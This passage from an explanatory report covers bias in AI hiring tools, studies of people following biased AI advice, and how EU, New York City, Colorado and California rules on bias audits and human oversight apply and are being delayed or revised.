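The messages in the first experiment had no visible downside on the samples where the AI was right, but they might have one elsewhere. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less. Having the AI explain its advice is another common proposal, but a review they cite found no significant benefit from it.

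None of these experiments concerned race or gender, but the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues did. Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before screening candidates were 13 per cent more likely to choose people whose race went against stereotypes about the job's status. The University of Washington reported this as a 13 per cent fall in bias. An increase of that size would raise a 40 per cent chance of selection to about 45 per cent. Since participants' test scores did not help predict their choices, taking the test may have worked mainly as a reminder to think about race. It is unknown how long such a reminder lasts.

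### What European law requires

Ordinary discrimination law applies to employers whatever tools they use. American federal law, for example, forbids them to reject applicants because of race or sex, and protects white men as well as Black women. But an applicant rarely learns that software played a part, let alone how it affected other applicants. Newer laws therefore add duties to test AI, disclose its use or supervise it.

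The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes the most detailed duties. It classes AI tools for recruitment and other sensitive decisions as high-risk. Providers of these tools must use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and must look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

A company can hardly check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, relaxes this restriction. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, is not enough. They must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation extends this permission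 to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which is the feedback loop that Taori and Hashimoto studied. It does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control where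 they consider it disproportionate.

Employers cannot yet be held to most of this. The high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

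The amendment also relaxed companies' duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### New York City's audits and Colorado's replacement law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 of 2021 since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate automated hiring tools in order to combat discrimination. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

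The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the rate for the most selected group. In the invented example with selection rates of 56 and 38 per cent, the ratio would be 38/56, or 0.68. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The calculation also ignores qualifications, so the audit would not show that the tool in that example had equal error rates for both groups.

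Combining race and sex is a strength, as the University of Washington audit's results for Black men showed. Enforcement may also become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive action in general from the responsible city department, which has gained money and staff.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that went further. It sought to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by imposing obligations on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new version applies from 1 January 2027.

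According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the replacement covers tools that make, guide or assist important decisions about people, including hiring, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An organisation of any size must give notice that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, but cannot demand changes to opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected applicant could therefore correct a wrong employment date, but would not learn from the explanation whether the tool scored other groups higher.

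The details were still unsettled in early December 2026. Colorado's attorney general issued revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, expects final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply, or staggered deadlines starting with the duty to provide meaningful human review.

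### Can a human reviewer catch the bias?

These laws treat human involvement differently. Europe requires it as a safeguard. In New York City, it can exempt a tool, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other conclusions. California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, exempt a tool if a person is properly involved. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

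The participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues nearly met this description, since they could read every résumé and choose freely. They still followed severely biased advice about 90 per cent of the time for well-paid jobs. If reviewers accept a tool's advice in 90 cases out of 100 and decide without bias in the rest, a gap of 10 percentage points in the tool's recommendations shrinks only to 9. Exempting the tool because a person reviews its output would then remove most of the legal protection, even though the review provides very little protection in practice. Colorado's wording, which includes tools that only guide or assist, fits this evidence better.

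Europe's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. Vicente and Matute's third experiment tested something close to this requirement, and users who were warned followed the AI's errors about as often as those who weren't. Professional recruiters who face legal consequences might do better than online volunteers, but a company could satisfy the wording with a training video and never learn whether its recruiters did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the usual methods of testing compliance are hard to apply to this requirement.

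Human reviewers are still useful because they can notice that a tool has misread a foreign degree, hear an appeal and take responsibility for the result. These tasks don't necessarily reduce a consistent bias, but an employer can measure whether its reviewers do. It could record the tool's recommendations and the final decisions, and compare the gaps between groups before and after review. It could also put matched applications with different names through the whole process, including the reviewers. If the gap is the same before and after review, the employer has to fix or replace the tool.
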